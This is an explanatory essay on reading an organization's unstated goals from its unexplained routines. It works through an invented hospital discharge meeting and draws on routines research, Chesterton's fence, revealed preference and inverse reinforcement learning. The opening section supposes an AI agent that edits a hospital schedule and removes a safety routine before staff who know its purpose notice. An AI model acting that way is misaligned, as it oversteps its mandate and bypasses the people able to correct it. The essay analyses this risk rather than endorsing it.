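# Reading an organization's unexplained routines as evidence about its unstated goals

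## What does it mean to read goals from unexplained routines?

Organizations do much of their work through routines, which are recurring patterns of action that several people carry out together, such as hiring a clerk, handing over a night shift or sending a patient home. A routine is unexplained when an observer can find no written reason for it and nobody on the spot can readily give one. Reading goals from such a routine means treating it as evidence of what people in the organization want. They keep doing it despite the effort it takes, so it may protect something they value but never wrote down. It may also be a leftover, a compromise or a mistake.

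In an invented case, a hospital gives an AI agent (software that plans and carries out work in many steps) a single instruction, to shorten the time between a doctor's decision to discharge a patient and the patient's departure. The agent finds from the ward's timestamps that a nurse and a pharmacist always spend fifteen minutes together before a patient leaves. No policy mentions the meeting, and the electronic record has no field for it. The ward manager, who arrived two years ago, thinks the ward has always worked that way. At forty discharges a day, the meetings take twenty hours of staff time. Eliminating them would shorten the discharge time without worsening any other measure in the agent's data.

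The timestamps would look the same under any of three possible explanations. The pair may be catching dangerous prescriptions. The pharmacy may have insisted on the meeting years ago, after a quarrel over who answers for errors. Or the two may once have had to sign a paper form, and the hospital scrapped the form but kept the meeting.

The problem is now practical because organizations give AI agents long tasks and access to schedules, records and messages, and let them work out the steps. If a new employee proposed dropping the meeting, a colleague would probably object before anything changed. An agent that can edit the discharge schedule directly may finish its changes before anyone who knows the reason for the routine notices.

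### The routine people describe and the routine they perform

The organization theorist Martha Feldman and her co-author Anat Rafaeli, in *Organizational Routines as Sources of Connections and Understandings* (2002), drew on what earlier definitions had in common to define routines as recurring patterns of behaviour by multiple members of an organization performing its tasks. The economist Geoffrey Hodgson, in *The Concept of a Routine* (2004), also reports a consensus that individuals have habits and groups have routines. A nurse who always rereads her own notes has a habit, whereas the discharge meeting is a routine because it needs the pharmacist to attend.

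Feldman and Pentland (2003), in *Reconceptualizing organizational routines as a source of flexibility and change*, distinguish two aspects of a routine, using terms adapted from the sociologist Bruno Latour. The ostensive aspect is the routine in principle, the general idea people have in mind when they name it. The performative aspect is the routine in practice, the particular actions that particular people take at particular times and places. When asked what the meeting is, the nurse in the invented hospital answers, "We go over the medicines." But the meetings vary over a week. On Monday the two of them compare drug lists. On Tuesday they mostly discuss whether a man with poor eyesight can read his labels, and on Friday they finish early and talk about a different patient. Feldman and Pentland argue that a routine needs both aspects, because people rely on the general idea to recognize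 and repeat the pattern, and nothing happens unless someone performs it.

A written procedure is something else again. In a later survey of the field, Feldman, Pentland and colleagues, in *What Is Routine Dynamics?*, describe a persistent tendency among researchers to mistake the document for the routine. They cite the anthropologist Lucy Suchman's study of an office that filed papers in triplicate. The procedure had seven clearly defined steps. In real cases the steps quickly became complicated, and the staff used their practical sense so that, at the end, the file would look as if they had followed the sequence. That is awkward for anyone who studies an organization through its files. An agent with access to documents and logs, and no view of the ward, may see a tidy sequence that the staff assembled afterwards. (Suchman was writing about people and paper; the extension to software agents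 is an inference, though a short one.)

Hodgson would object to defining routines by behaviour. For him a routine is a stored capacity to act in a certain way when the right cue comes. He compares routines to birds, which he defines by their capacity to fly, so that a bird on a branch is still a bird. A firm likewise keeps its routines overnight, when nobody is performing them. Feldman and Pentland's tradition emphasizes what people actually do, which is a more usable definition for an observer, because actions are what an observer can see. But an observer who relies on actions alone could misjudge the discharge meeting. Suppose a dangerous prescription comes up once in two hundred discharges. An agent that watched fifty meetings would then have about a 78 percent chance of seeing no error caught. After seeing two people agree fifty times that everything was fine, it might conclude that the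 meeting did nothing, even though the capacity to catch an error was there throughout.

### Stated and unstated goals

A stated goal is an aim that an organization declares or gives to an agent. In the invented hospital, faster discharge is a stated goal. An unstated goal is something the organization or its members want to protect or achieve but have not declared. Perhaps the ward staff want to prevent drug interactions that would bring a patient back in three days, but nobody thought to include that in an instruction about discharge times.

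The sociologist Charles Perrow made a related distinction between official and operative goals in a 1961 article on organizational goals, which used the voluntary general hospital as its main illustration. Official goals are the general purposes stated in charters, annual reports and other public statements. Perrow called them "purposely vague and general", as quoted on the site Quotewise. They leave out how to choose among different ways of reaching a goal, which of several goals comes first, and what groups inside the organization are pursuing for themselves. Operative goals are the ends that an organization's actual operating policies serve, and Perrow thought a researcher has to look at those policies to find them.

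The management scholar Steven Kerr (1975) used health care to illustrate the difference between official and operative goals. "All Americans are entitled to health care" is an official goal that offends almost nobody. The corresponding operative goal has to specify where the money will come from, so fewer people accept it. Vague official goals can still be useful. UNC's *SOCI110 Module 2* teaches that official goals supply legitimacy, while operative goals direct employees and guide decisions.

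Perrow's distinction between official and operative goals is not quite the same as the distinction between stated and unstated goals. An operative goal can be written down explicitly, as in a budget memo, which makes it a stated goal that the public doesn't see. An unstated goal may also have no policy behind it, only a nurse and a pharmacist who think something is worth fifteen minutes. Perrow's reason for looking at practice still applies, though. An organization's declared aims don't fully determine what it does, so we have to learn the rest from its conduct.

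Conduct can also mislead observers about an organization's goals. Kerr's main subject was systems that reward the behaviour their designers are trying to discourage. If people do what such a system rewards, an observer who infers the organization's goals from their behaviour will conclude that it wants what it is trying to discourage. People can also take part in a routine without endorsing it. Feldman and colleagues describe routines as ostensibly directed at tasks, and add that some participants may not want the task accomplished. So a practice's persistence is some evidence that it serves a goal, but weaker evidence of which goal it serves or whose goal it is.

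### What Chesterton's fence requires

People who argue for leaving unexplained practices alone often cite a parable by the English writer G. K. Chesterton, from the chapter "The Drift from Domesticity" in his 1929 book *The Thing*. A reformer finds a fence or gate across a road and says, "I don't see the use of this; let us clear it away." A more intelligent reformer refuses and tells him to go away and think. Once the first reformer can come back and say that he does see its use, the second may allow him to destroy it.

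Chesterton's argument assumes that people build fences deliberately, because they have some reason to think the fence will be good for somebody. If a fence now looks meaningless, the observer has probably missed a whole side of the matter. *On Chesterton's Fence* (Muehlenberg, 2022) reprints the passage, in which Chesterton goes on to say that nobody should destroy a social institution until they have "really seen it as an historical institution".

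None of this forbids taking the fence down. Chesterton says a reformer who knows the history might discover that the purposes were bad, that they have since become bad, or that the institution no longer serves them. Any of these could justify removal. He even thought that understanding a custom gave a person the best right to break it. Joan of Arc, for example, was especially justified in not wearing a skirt because she knew why women wore them.

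The parable is less exact than its reputation suggests, though, because it sets two different tests. In the dialogue, the reformer must see the *use* of the fence, meaning what it does. In the commentary, he must know how it arose and what its builders intended. A farmer could know that a fence keeps his sheep off the road without knowing who built it. The usual modern wording is closer to the second test. In *Chesterton's fence* (2014), an entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety researchers, the principle is to hold off on reforms until one understands the reasoning behind the existing state of affairs.

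Some routines have reasons that nobody can recover. In a chapter defending the family household, Chesterton concluded that people who cannot see its use "had much better preserve it". An organization that applied this rule strictly would keep every practice whose author left without explaining it, including mistakes.

### Origin, effect and authority

Asking for the reason behind a routine can mean asking why it exists, what it does now, or whether anyone with the authority to decide wants that effect. It helps to ask these questions separately, because an agent can have a good answer to one and no answer to the others.

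The origin of a routine is harder to establish than the origin of a fence, because routines do sometimes grow. *Organizational Routines as a Source of Continuous Change* (Feldman, 2000) is based on four years, and about 1,750 hours, that Feldman spent with the housing department of a large American state university. She chose five annual routines, including hiring, budgeting and moving students into their halls, because she expected them to resist change, but most were changing substantially. At the start, applicants for jobs in the halls applied to each hall separately and might receive several offers or rejections. By the end, they submitted one application, went through a central screening, interviewed in the halls of interest and could receive only one offer. The steps were still application, screening, interview and decision, but people carried them out quite differently. Feldman traced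 such changes to the participants, who saw how the last round had turned out and adjusted the next one.

This is one department, which limits how far the pattern generalizes, but it is enough to weaken Chesterton's premise. Routines can arise in several ways, including bargains between rival groups. One that took shape through many small adjustments may have no single person whose reason explains it, even if each adjustment made sense to somebody. The agent in the hospital could search the archive for the memo that set up the fifteen-minute meeting and find nothing, because the meeting began as a two-minute question in a corridor.

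A routine's current effects can include some that nobody planned. In the 2002 paper, Feldman and Rafaeli argued that routines connect people who would otherwise not deal with one another, and that these connections may be an important result. In their example, a manager who wants to hire a programmer has to talk to accounting about the budget, the benefits office about pay and public relations about the advertisement. Whoever gets the job, she learns more about how the organization works. The example is constructed, and the paper makes a theoretical case without measuring the effect, so an agent can use it to decide what to look for but not to estimate the size of the benefit. On the invented ward, new nurses might learn from the meeting which drugs worry the pharmacists. Discharge records wouldn't show that benefit, and it could be real even if the meeting began for a different reason.

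Observation alone cannot show whether anyone in authority wants a routine's effect. Feldman and colleagues describe a Danish university research lab whose directors worked around the university's hiring rules because the rules made it hard to hire the people they wanted. An observer of the hiring could have inferred the directors' goal fairly well, but would have been wrong to treat it as the university's goal. The behaviour itself does not show which of the two goals should prevail. The attempt to satisfy both eventually changed how the directors themselves saw the lab's work.

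It is also hard to tell what people want from a routine when they have never noticed its effect. The hospital's chief nurse may have no view on the discharge meeting because no one has ever proposed ending it. If she has an unstated goal, she would recognize it once told what the meeting does. An agent that asks her permission to cut fifteen minutes therefore also needs to tell her what else might be lost.

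Suppose the agent does learn that the meeting began after a patient went home with two blood thinners and died, and that the prescribing software now blocks that combination. The agent has then met Chesterton's standard, and it has a decent case that the meeting is no longer needed for its original purpose. It still does not know what else the pair catch, or whether the chief nurse would consider the training worth twenty staff hours a day. It could find out what else they catch by watching more meetings, or by comparing wards that hold them with wards that don't, but it would have to ask the chief nurse about the training.

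## Where do routines come from, and whose goals do they carry?

The discharge meeting might be a safety check, a settlement after a quarrel or the remains of a paper form. Researchers explain routines in general in much the same ways, and add that people may copy a practice from elsewhere or keep it up because outsiders expect to see it. The agent should care which explanation is right, because each makes the meeting evidence of something different. If the nurse and the pharmacist worked it out together to solve a problem, an observer can learn what they were trying to do. If it settled a quarrel, the observer learns more about who could insist on what.

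People usually forget where a routine came from long before they stop following it. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, argue that routines pass on the lessons of experience, but not the history behind them, to people who were not there. Lorenz, in *Organisational Routines In the Light of ‘Old’ Evolutionary Economics*, quotes the economist John R. Commons, who in 1934 described a new worker gradually learning what others expect of him. The worker eventually forgets that it was ever new and can't explain it to outsiders. We should therefore expect the ward manager's answer about the meeting to be vague whatever the meeting's origin, so it doesn't help the agent choose between the explanations.

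### Skill that people cannot easily describe

Michael Cohen and Paul Bacdayan produced routines in a laboratory, where they knew the goal because they had set it. In *Organizational Routines Are Stored as Procedural Memory* (1994), they had pairs of people play a card game together until each pair settled into a way of playing. Egidi repeated the experiment with many pairs in *Routines, Hierarchies of Problems, Procedural Behaviour* (1995). He explains that each player has to discover his own sub-goals and coordinate with his partner to reach the final goal.

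The game, Target the Two, uses six cards: the two, three and four of hearts and the two, three and four of clubs. Each of the two players holds one card, another lies on a spot called the target, and the rest lie on the table. A hand ends when the two of hearts reaches the target. One player may swap her card with the target card only if the colours match, and the other only if the numbers match. They may not talk. Suppose the four of clubs is on the target and the colour player holds the two of hearts. She can't play it, because one card is black and the other red. But if her partner holds the four of hearts, he can swap it for the four of clubs, a move that makes sense only because it lets her play the two next.

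With practice, the pairs developed interlocking patterns of play that had the main characteristics of organizational routines. Cohen and Bacdayan argue from the players' behaviour that each player stored their own part in procedural memory, the memory for how to do things such as ride a bicycle. This kind of memory works fairly automatically, and people have trouble putting its contents into words.

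A routine with this origin is good evidence that its participants once had a task and found a way to do it. It is also decent evidence of what the task was, provided the situation hasn't changed too much since. Cohen and Bacdayan warn that people can carry a practised sequence over into situations that don't suit it. The nurse and the pharmacist might keep comparing two drug lists, quickly and well, for years after the record system merged them.

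The experiment also bears on how an agent should ask about a routine. If each person holds only half of it, in a form she can't easily describe, then "We go over the medicines" may be about as much as an interview will get. The agent would probably learn more by giving the pair an invented patient with a dangerous combination of drugs and watching what they do. (This stretches a two-player card game a long way, and hospital staff, unlike the players, are free to talk.)

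### Routines as truces

Unlike Cohen and Bacdayan's players, who wanted the same card on the same spot, colleagues often want different things. In their 1982 book *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter explained how colleagues work together anyway. They wrote that routine operation involves "a comprehensive truce in intra organizational conflict". In *Applying organizational routines in understanding organizational change* (2005), Becker, Lazaric and colleagues, including Nelson and Winter, quote the phrase and explain that people can coordinate only if they can predict one another to some degree. They can still coordinate while having the same ritual quarrel every month, but not if the conflict keeps taking new forms. So each side stops pressing some of its claims and does its part.

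A truce doesn't require anyone to be satisfied, or even obedient. Becker and colleagues also quote Nelson and Winter's remark that routine operation is compatible with slippage, defiance "and even sabotage". An observer can therefore infer from such a routine what each group could accept when the conflict ended, and something about how strong each group was at the time, though both might have preferred a different arrangement.

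If the discharge meeting is a truce, the pharmacists wanted a say in what patients take home, and the nurses decided they could tolerate losing fifteen minutes. Nelson and Winter warned that a change that looks obvious and easy to an outsider may be unacceptable to insiders, who see it as a threat to the political balance. An agent with a discharge target is such an outsider.

The idea has been tested less than its familiarity would suggest. Lorenz points out that Nelson and Winter gave the political side of routines only five pages, and that later researchers mostly studied the cognitive side.

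### A price cut that everybody wanted

Mark Zbaracki and Mark Bergen, who also found little evidence on how truces work, studied price changes at a manufacturing firm. They report in *When Truces Collapse* (2010) that the truce between sales and marketing held for minor price changes, but major ones exposed the departments' hidden conflict. In *The Anatomy of a Price Cut*, Zbaracki, Levy and Bergen (2007) describe in detail one episode at what appears to be the same firm, a billion-dollar maker of machinery parts in the American Midwest. The researchers spent more than 720 hours in the field over two years, interviewed 27 people involved in pricing and sat in on pricing meetings.

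Every summer the firm began revising the prices of about 8,000 products. Marketing staff at headquarters set the list prices, and the sales force then negotiated discounts with individual customers. Marketing thought mainly about competitors and the people who used the parts, while the sales force thought about the distributors who bought them. In an ordinary year the two groups never had to reconcile these views, and when a change was small, people gave way even if they disliked it. The division was also useful because marketing kept prices in line with the market as a whole and sales adjusted them to particular deals. Together they covered most of what an economist would want the firm to consider, although no single person or group considered it all.

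Then the firm built two new production facilities, and its variable costs on one product line fell by 30 percent. Everyone agreed that prices on that line should come down. Marketing proposed cutting the list price by nearly a third, because customers and competitors could see list prices, and distributors would find it harder to pocket a cut their customers knew about. The salespeople wanted selective discounts, because they thought distributors would pocket a list-price cut and the firm would give money away to customers who bought little from that line anyway. One salesperson complained that on 80 percent of the business "we lowered for no reason at all". A pricing analyst recalled expecting one argument to end in punches.

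The truce broke because the price cut was so large that the firm had to settle who its customer was and which of its many figures counted as the price. Each group had built its standing on a different answer. More analysis might have helped, but the firm didn't have the data, and Zbaracki and colleagues suspect that the two sides would just have argued about how to analyse it instead.

An observer could have misread this firm's goals from its conduct both before and after the price cut. The firm had two views of the customer and a routine that spared it from choosing between them, but years of orderly price changes might have suggested a single settled view. The observer might then have taken the final decision, a list-price cut of about 25 percent, as a sign that the firm had chosen marketing's view, though the vice-president who approved it said he would probably not have picked it himself.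 Zbaracki and colleagues attribute the recommendation largely to the pricing team having more marketing people than sales people. Safavi and Omidvar (2015), in *Organizational routines during mergers*, summarize the 2010 article and give a different reason, that marketing argued in the abstract language of economics, which was less accessible to the sales people. Under both explanations, marketing won for reasons other than a company-wide preference for its plan.

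This evidence comes from one firm, and the researchers chose the episode because it was the most vivid they had, though they saw milder versions of the same pattern in the firm's other pricing decisions. Safavi and Omidvar's own case supports the same conclusion. When the University of Edinburgh absorbed Edinburgh College of Art, it tried to centralize the college's administration. Safavi and Omidvar followed two routines, admissions and budget allocation. One became fully centralized, and the attempt to centralize the other failed. They attribute the difference to the participants' standing and each routine's wider setting. A routine may therefore survive an attempt at reform just because influential people defended it.

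Replacing one truce with another also requires a certain position in the organization. *Truce Breaking and Remaking* (2015), a chapter, examines the chief executive's role in changing such routines, drawing on the private archives of John Reed, who ran Citibank during its 1990 financial crisis. A software agent with editing rights over a schedule can easily break a truce, but it has no standing to negotiate a new one.

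### Lessons from luck and from practice

Organizations also keep routines because good results happened to follow them. In Levitt and March's account of trial and error, people use a routine more when they associate it with success and less when they associate it with failure. But success and failure have many causes, so people can feel sure they have learned something and be wrong about what caused the result. Levitt and March call this superstitious learning. An organization in good times becomes attached to whatever it tried early on, because almost anything it does will seem to work. If times are bad enough, nothing seems to work, and it keeps changing its routines to no benefit.

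Safety routines are especially prone to this because the events they guard against are rare. Suppose one discharge in 5,000 ends in serious harm from a prescription, whatever the staff do, and the invented hospital starts holding its meetings after one such case. At forty discharges a day, it has about a 62 percent chance of getting through the next two months without another case, even if the meetings are useless. If it does, the staff will remember that the harm stopped after they started meeting. An agent that cancelled the meetings and concluded from two months without harm that this was safe would be making the same mistake.

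A superstitious routine can still reveal goals, because the people who started it were sincerely worried about something, even if the routine didn't help. The agent could correctly learn from a useless meeting that the ward cares about prescription errors, and would be wrong only if it concluded that the meeting prevents them.

In Levitt and March's competency trap, by contrast, the routine does its job, but the organization could have had a better one. People get better at a routine the more they use it, and because it then succeeds more often, they use it even more. They never practise the alternative enough to find out how good it could be.

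A formula that Levitt and March take from studies of aircraft production can show how the trap works. The labour cost of the nth airframe is roughly Cₙ = C₁ × n⁻ᵃ, where C₁ is the cost of the first one and a larger value of a means that costs fall faster. Suppose that a ward sends a patient home on an intravenous drip twice a month, that arranging this took an hour the first time, and that a is 0.3. By the hundredth patient, after about four years, the staff need only fifteen minutes. A proposed new routine takes forty minutes the first time and improves at the same rate. The tenth attempt still takes twenty minutes, so after a five-month trial the ward would probably go back to the old routine. If the staff had continued with the new one, they would have matched their old time at about the twenty-sixth patient and needed only ten minutes by the hundredth.

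Staff in this position who say they prefer the old routine are telling the truth, because they are faster with it. But an observer can't infer that they would still prefer it after equal practice with both. Levitt and March add that traps are less stable when the alternative is much better, and less likely when people learn a new routine quickly. They cite the standard typewriter keyboard as a familiar example and argue that efficiency often doesn't adequately explain histories of this kind.

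### Practices kept up for an audience

Some routines come from outside the organization. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organizations adopt practices that society regards as proper to appear legitimate and keep public support, whether or not the practices help with the work. They also argued that organizations often keep such practices only loosely connected to their staff's daily work, so that the practices don't interfere with it.

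Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell (1983) described three ways such practices spread, which Levitt and March summarize in terms borrowed from the study of disease. In coercive spread, a single source such as a government agency or professional association broadcasts a rule to everyone. In mimetic spread, a practice passes by contact, when consultants or new employees bring it from their previous workplace. In normative spread, a small group of experts or educators adopts a practice and passes it on to a whole profession. The discharge meeting could have arrived in any of these ways. A regulator may have recommended it, the previous ward manager may have brought it from another hospital, or the pharmacists may have learned at university that good wards hold one.

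The date an organization adopted a routine can help show whether it needed the routine or copied it. Levitt and March report research on civil service reform in American cities, in which the fit between the reform and the city explained early adoptions better than late ones, which looked more like imitation. By the same reasoning, the first hospital in a region to hold discharge meetings probably had a problem that the meetings solved, while the thirtieth may have been copying the others. But Levitt and March also report that, for new technologies, fit seems to matter more than imitation, so an agent shouldn't assume that a practice serves no purpose because every hospital has it.

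Even a routine kept purely for display is evidence of what inspectors, insurers or patients expect, and of the hospital's wish for their approval. That wish can be sensible, because a hospital that loses its accreditation may also lose its funding, which would hurt patients. If the agent measured only the meeting's effect on prescription errors, it would find no benefit and would miss the reason for holding it.

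### Why there may be no single preference to find

Whichever of these origins a routine has, it is evidence about somebody's goals, even if that person is an inspector or a pharmacist who retired years ago. There are good reasons to doubt that an agent can always combine this evidence into an account of the hospital's own goals.

Herbert Simon, in *On the Concept of Organizational Goal* (1964), doubted that organizations' decisions usually aim at one goal. Decision-makers look for a course of action that satisfies a whole set of requirements, and Simon thought the whole set was better called the goal than any one requirement in it. One of his examples was choosing a diet. If a planner looks for the cheapest foods that supply enough calories and vitamins, we say that low cost is the goal and nutrition is a constraint. But the planner could instead fix the budget and look for the most nutritious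 diet, and might well choose the same foods.

The hospital's instruction to shorten discharge times singles out one requirement in this way. The agent has to find the others itself, and the routines it is considering removing may be its best evidence of them.

Simon's account still allows for a single set of requirements that everyone accepts. Richard Cyert and James March, in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), described the organization as a coalition of managers, workers, suppliers, customers and others who make different demands on it. The members bargain over goals without ever settling all their conflicts. They get by because each department deals with its own part of the problem, everyone accepts results that are merely good enough, and conflicting goals get attention at different times. Becker and colleagues present Nelson and Winter's truce as a reformulation of this idea.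 An observer's inferences may then depend on when they watch. The hospital might spend January clearing beds and then, after an incident in March, slow every discharge to check prescriptions, so an average of the two periods would describe a policy that nobody chose.

People can also pursue conflicting goals within one routine. In *Routine Regulation*, Salvato and Rerup (2018) traced how staff at Alessi, an Italian design company, pursued both design and efficiency when developing new products.

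A coalition can lack a consistent preference even when each of its members has one. Suppose three departments in the invented hospital must choose between keeping the meeting, replacing it with an on-screen checklist, and having neither. Nursing wants as much checking as possible. The pharmacy is short of staff, so it prefers the checklist, and it would rather have no check than send someone to every discharge. Bed management wants speed. It likes the checklist least because every patient would have to wait until someone filled it in, whereas two busy people can cut a meeting short.

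| Department | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing | Meeting | Checklist | Neither |
| Pharmacy | Checklist | Neither | Meeting |
| Bed management | Neither | Meeting | Checklist |

If the departments vote on two options at a time, the meeting beats the checklist, because nursing and bed management both prefer it. The checklist beats having neither, because nursing and the pharmacy prefer it. But having neither beats the meeting, because the pharmacy and bed management prefer that. The majority's preferences are circular, a possibility that the French mathematician Condorcet described in 1785. No set of scores could represent them, because the meeting would have to score higher than the checklist, the checklist higher than having neither, and having neither higher than the meeting.

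The outcome then depends on the order of the votes, because whichever option is left out of the first vote wins the second. If the departments first choose between the checklist and having neither, the checklist wins, then loses to the meeting. If they first choose between the meeting and the checklist, the meeting wins, then loses to having neither. An agent that finds the meeting still in place might conclude that the hospital values it most, when the meeting's survival shows only how someone ordered the votes.

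Cycles like this arise only from a particular pattern of disagreement. If bed management ranked the checklist second instead of last, the checklist would beat both alternatives and the hospital would have a clear majority preference. The departments probably agree about plenty of other things, and none of them would vote to send patients home without their medicines. Hospitals don't often decide by vote, but a manager who compares proposals as they reach her and approves whichever has more support will run into the same problem.

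*Organisational learning and the organisational link* (Mangolte, 2000) compares several of these theories, including Simon's earlier work and Nelson and Winter's, and finds that authors who see an organization mainly as a processor of information tend to play down its politics. An agent that looks for a single preference behind a hospital's behaviour similarly overlooks the hospital's politics.

### Reading the discharge meeting by its origin

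The table shows what each origin would mean for the meeting. The signs are inferences from the research above, and no study found so far has tested whether an observer could use them to correctly identify a routine's origin.

| Origin | What the meeting reveals | Signs the agent could look for | What removal would risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored skill | What the pair were trying to do when they learned to work together | They handle a test case better than they can explain it, and things go less smoothly with a stand-in | Losing an ability that no document preserves |
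| Truce | What each department could live with when the dispute ended | Small changes pass quietly and large ones cause anger; each department guards its own part | Reopening the dispute, perhaps over matters other than the meeting |
| Competency trap | That the meeting works and the staff are good at it, but not that they would prefer it after equal practice with an alternative | The ward gave up alternatives after short trials, and other wards do well with them | A period of slower or worse work while people learn |
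| Superstitious learning | What the staff were worried about | The meeting began just after a rare bad event, and wards without one do no worse over a long period | Little direct harm, but the worry would remain with nothing in place to address it |
| Imitation or display | What outsiders expect, and the hospital's wish for their approval | The hospital adopted it late, in the same form as its neighbours, and staff are stricter about it before inspections | Losing accreditation, funding or trust |

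A routine can have more than one of these origins. Suppose the agent finds that the meetings began in the week after a patient died. That fits a useful check and a superstitious one equally well. Then it finds an email from the same month that shows the chief pharmacist agreeing to send someone to every discharge if the head of nursing stops the ward from sending down prescriptions after four in the afternoon. So the meeting is also half of a bargain. The staff have held thousands of meetings since, and have probably become good at them. If the agent replaced the meeting with software that caught every error the meeting would have caught, patients would be as safe as before, but the pharmacists might reasonably ask whether the four o'clock rule had ended too.

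## How can preferences be inferred from what people have left in place?

The discharge meeting could be a safety check, a truce or a leftover, and the agent still needs to work out how much weight to give its survival. Economists and computer scientists have ways to calculate this for one person whose choices are visible or have left traces. Small cases are easy to work out by hand and give a fair idea of which facts about a routine the agent should look for.

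### Choices that fit a single ranking

Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 that economists could start from what people choose, without first assuming anything about what they want. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she prefers the one she bought.

This works only if the ward manager's choices are consistent, which economists check with a rule called the weak axiom of revealed preference. If someone picks X when Y is available, she must not pick Y over X on another occasion when both are available. Suppose the manager has a spare hour of staff time. On Monday she can spend it on discharge meetings or training, and she picks the meetings. On Thursday she can choose between meetings, training and tidying the drug cupboard, and she picks training. Her choices break the rule, because no fixed ranking of the three options explains why adding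 one she didn't want changed her choice between the other two.

Sometimes the mistake is the observer's. The entry on preferences in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dinner guest who is offered an apple, the last piece of fruit in the basket. She politely takes nothing, but she would have taken the apple if there had also been an orange. She fails the test even though her wishes never changed. She likes apples but doesn't like taking the last piece of fruit, and the observer treated "the apple" as the same option both times. The ward manager might have an equally good explanation, such as an inspector coming on Friday to look at training records.

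Passing the test doesn't guarantee a single ranking either. Da Silva and Bonini (2026), in *Revealed Preference and Order Representation*, distinguish local consistency, where no choice directly reverses another, from global coherence, where all the choices fit one ranking. The three departments' votes on the discharge meeting were only locally consistent, because they were circular and so fit no single ranking, even though no vote directly reversed another.

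Choices also depend on beliefs. A nurse who skips a check because she thinks the software does it hasn't shown that she is indifferent to drug errors. Some philosophers would object to speaking of a hospital's preferences at all, because they take preferences to be states of mind. According to the Stanford entry, they still allow that an observer can interpret an institution's behavior as choice. That is probably enough for the agent, which mainly needs to know what people at the hospital would object to losing.

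### People who usually pick the better option

A step in a nurse's work often makes sense only because of a later step, unlike a shopper's purchase, which can be judged on its own. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied such sequential behaviour in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, a rule that scores states or outcomes, and the program learns by trial and error to get a high score. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and works out which reward function would best explain it.

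Ng and Russell's version assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal. That is too strict for people, because one clumsy moment would then prove that somebody didn't care about her vase. Later methods assume that people choose better options more often, though not always. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write the usual form of this assumption as

P(option) = exp(β × value of the option) / sum of exp(β × value) over all the options

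where β measures how reliably the person chooses well. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always picking the best option.

Suppose a woman is crossing a room with a vase in her direct path. Walking around it costs her 2 units of effort. Breaking it costs her 6 if she cares about the vase and nothing if she doesn't. With β = 1:

- P(detour, if she cares) = e⁻² / (e⁻² + e⁻⁶) ≈ 0.98
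- P(detour, if she doesn't) = e⁻² / (e⁻² + e⁰) ≈ 0.12

The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second, or about 8. If an observer starts out thinking that one person in five cares about vases, seeing this woman take one detour should raise their estimate of the chance that she cares to about 67 percent.

The ratio is quite sensitive to β. It falls to about 3 if people choose half as reliably and rises to about 56 if twice as reliably. Nobody has measured β for nurses and pharmacists, so the agent should treat any such figure as rough.

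The randomness in this rule has two interpretations. Jeon and colleagues derive the rule for a person who settles for options that are, on average, close enough to the best. Economists who study sequences of choices derived the same formula differently, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of both fields. They assume that the person picks the best option given everything she knows, and that her choice looks random because the observer knows less. That seems closer to life on a ward. If a meeting runs to forty minutes, the nurse has probably seen that the patient is confused, which the agent can't tell from a timestamp.

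With enough data, these methods work on real behaviour. Rawat and Rust report that researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, scenery and other factors, and that the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. But drivers make similar choices millions of times, and a map shows the alternatives. The hospital has only one discharge meeting, and nobody has recorded what the staff could have done instead.

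### Working backwards from a room

The agent also arrives after people have organized the ward, and usually hasn't seen them do it. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, argued that a place where people have been acting is itself evidence of their preferences, because they have already shaped it towards what they want. They also explained that instructions leave so much out because people easily forget to mention a preference that their surroundings already satisfy. Someone who tells a robot to go to the purple door may not think to add that it shouldn't break the vase on the way, since the vase has never been in any danger.

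In this method, a hypothetical person, Alice, acts in a room for some number of steps before the robot arrives. The robot sees only the final state, s₀. It scores any state by taking a weighted sum of its features, such as the number of broken vases. The weights, θ, represent what Alice wants, and the robot has to find them.

For any candidate θ, the method considers every path that Alice could have taken to s₀. It works out how likely she was to take each one, using the exponential choice rule and a model of how the room responds to her actions. Then it adds the probabilities:

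p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(trajectory | θ), over all trajectories that end in s₀

Finally, it searches for the θ that makes s₀ most likely, with a mild preference for small weights.

The vase example shows why the sum matters. Suppose the robot finds the vase intact but never saw the detour, and there was a 50 percent chance that the woman never crossed the room. If she cares about the vase, the probability of finding it intact is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.98, or 0.99. If she doesn't, it is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.12, or 0.56. The likelihood ratio drops from about 8 to about 1.8 because in many possible pasts the vase survived without anyone avoiding it.

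The method assumes that Alice got to s₀ by pursuing what she wanted, so the inferred reward tends to be highest at s₀, and a robot that optimized only this reward would usually stand still. Shah and colleagues therefore added the inferred reward to the reward for the robot's instruction, with a weight λ on the instruction. They tuned λ for their own method and for the methods they compared it with. In the hospital, λ would set how much of the ward's existing practice the agent may disturb to speed up discharges, and the right value can't be inferred from the ward's current state.

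### Vases, trains, apples and batteries

Shah and colleagues tested the method in small simulated rooms laid out as grids, comparing it with three simpler robots. The first followed its instruction literally. The second was penalized for any change in the room's features. The third was penalized for making states unreachable if they would have been reachable had it done nothing, for example by breaking something it couldn't mend.

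| Test | Literal instruction | Penalty for any change | Penalty for unreachable states | Inferring from the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the path | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples in a basket | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, full instruction | Succeeds | Only if the penalty is small | Only if the penalty is small | Succeeds |
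| Batteries, partial instruction | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Distant vase, Alice's start known | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

In the train test, the robot had to reach a door without stepping on a toy train that moved around a track. The robot penalized for any change broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is. An agent that tried to preserve a ward by keeping all its measurements constant could do similar damage.

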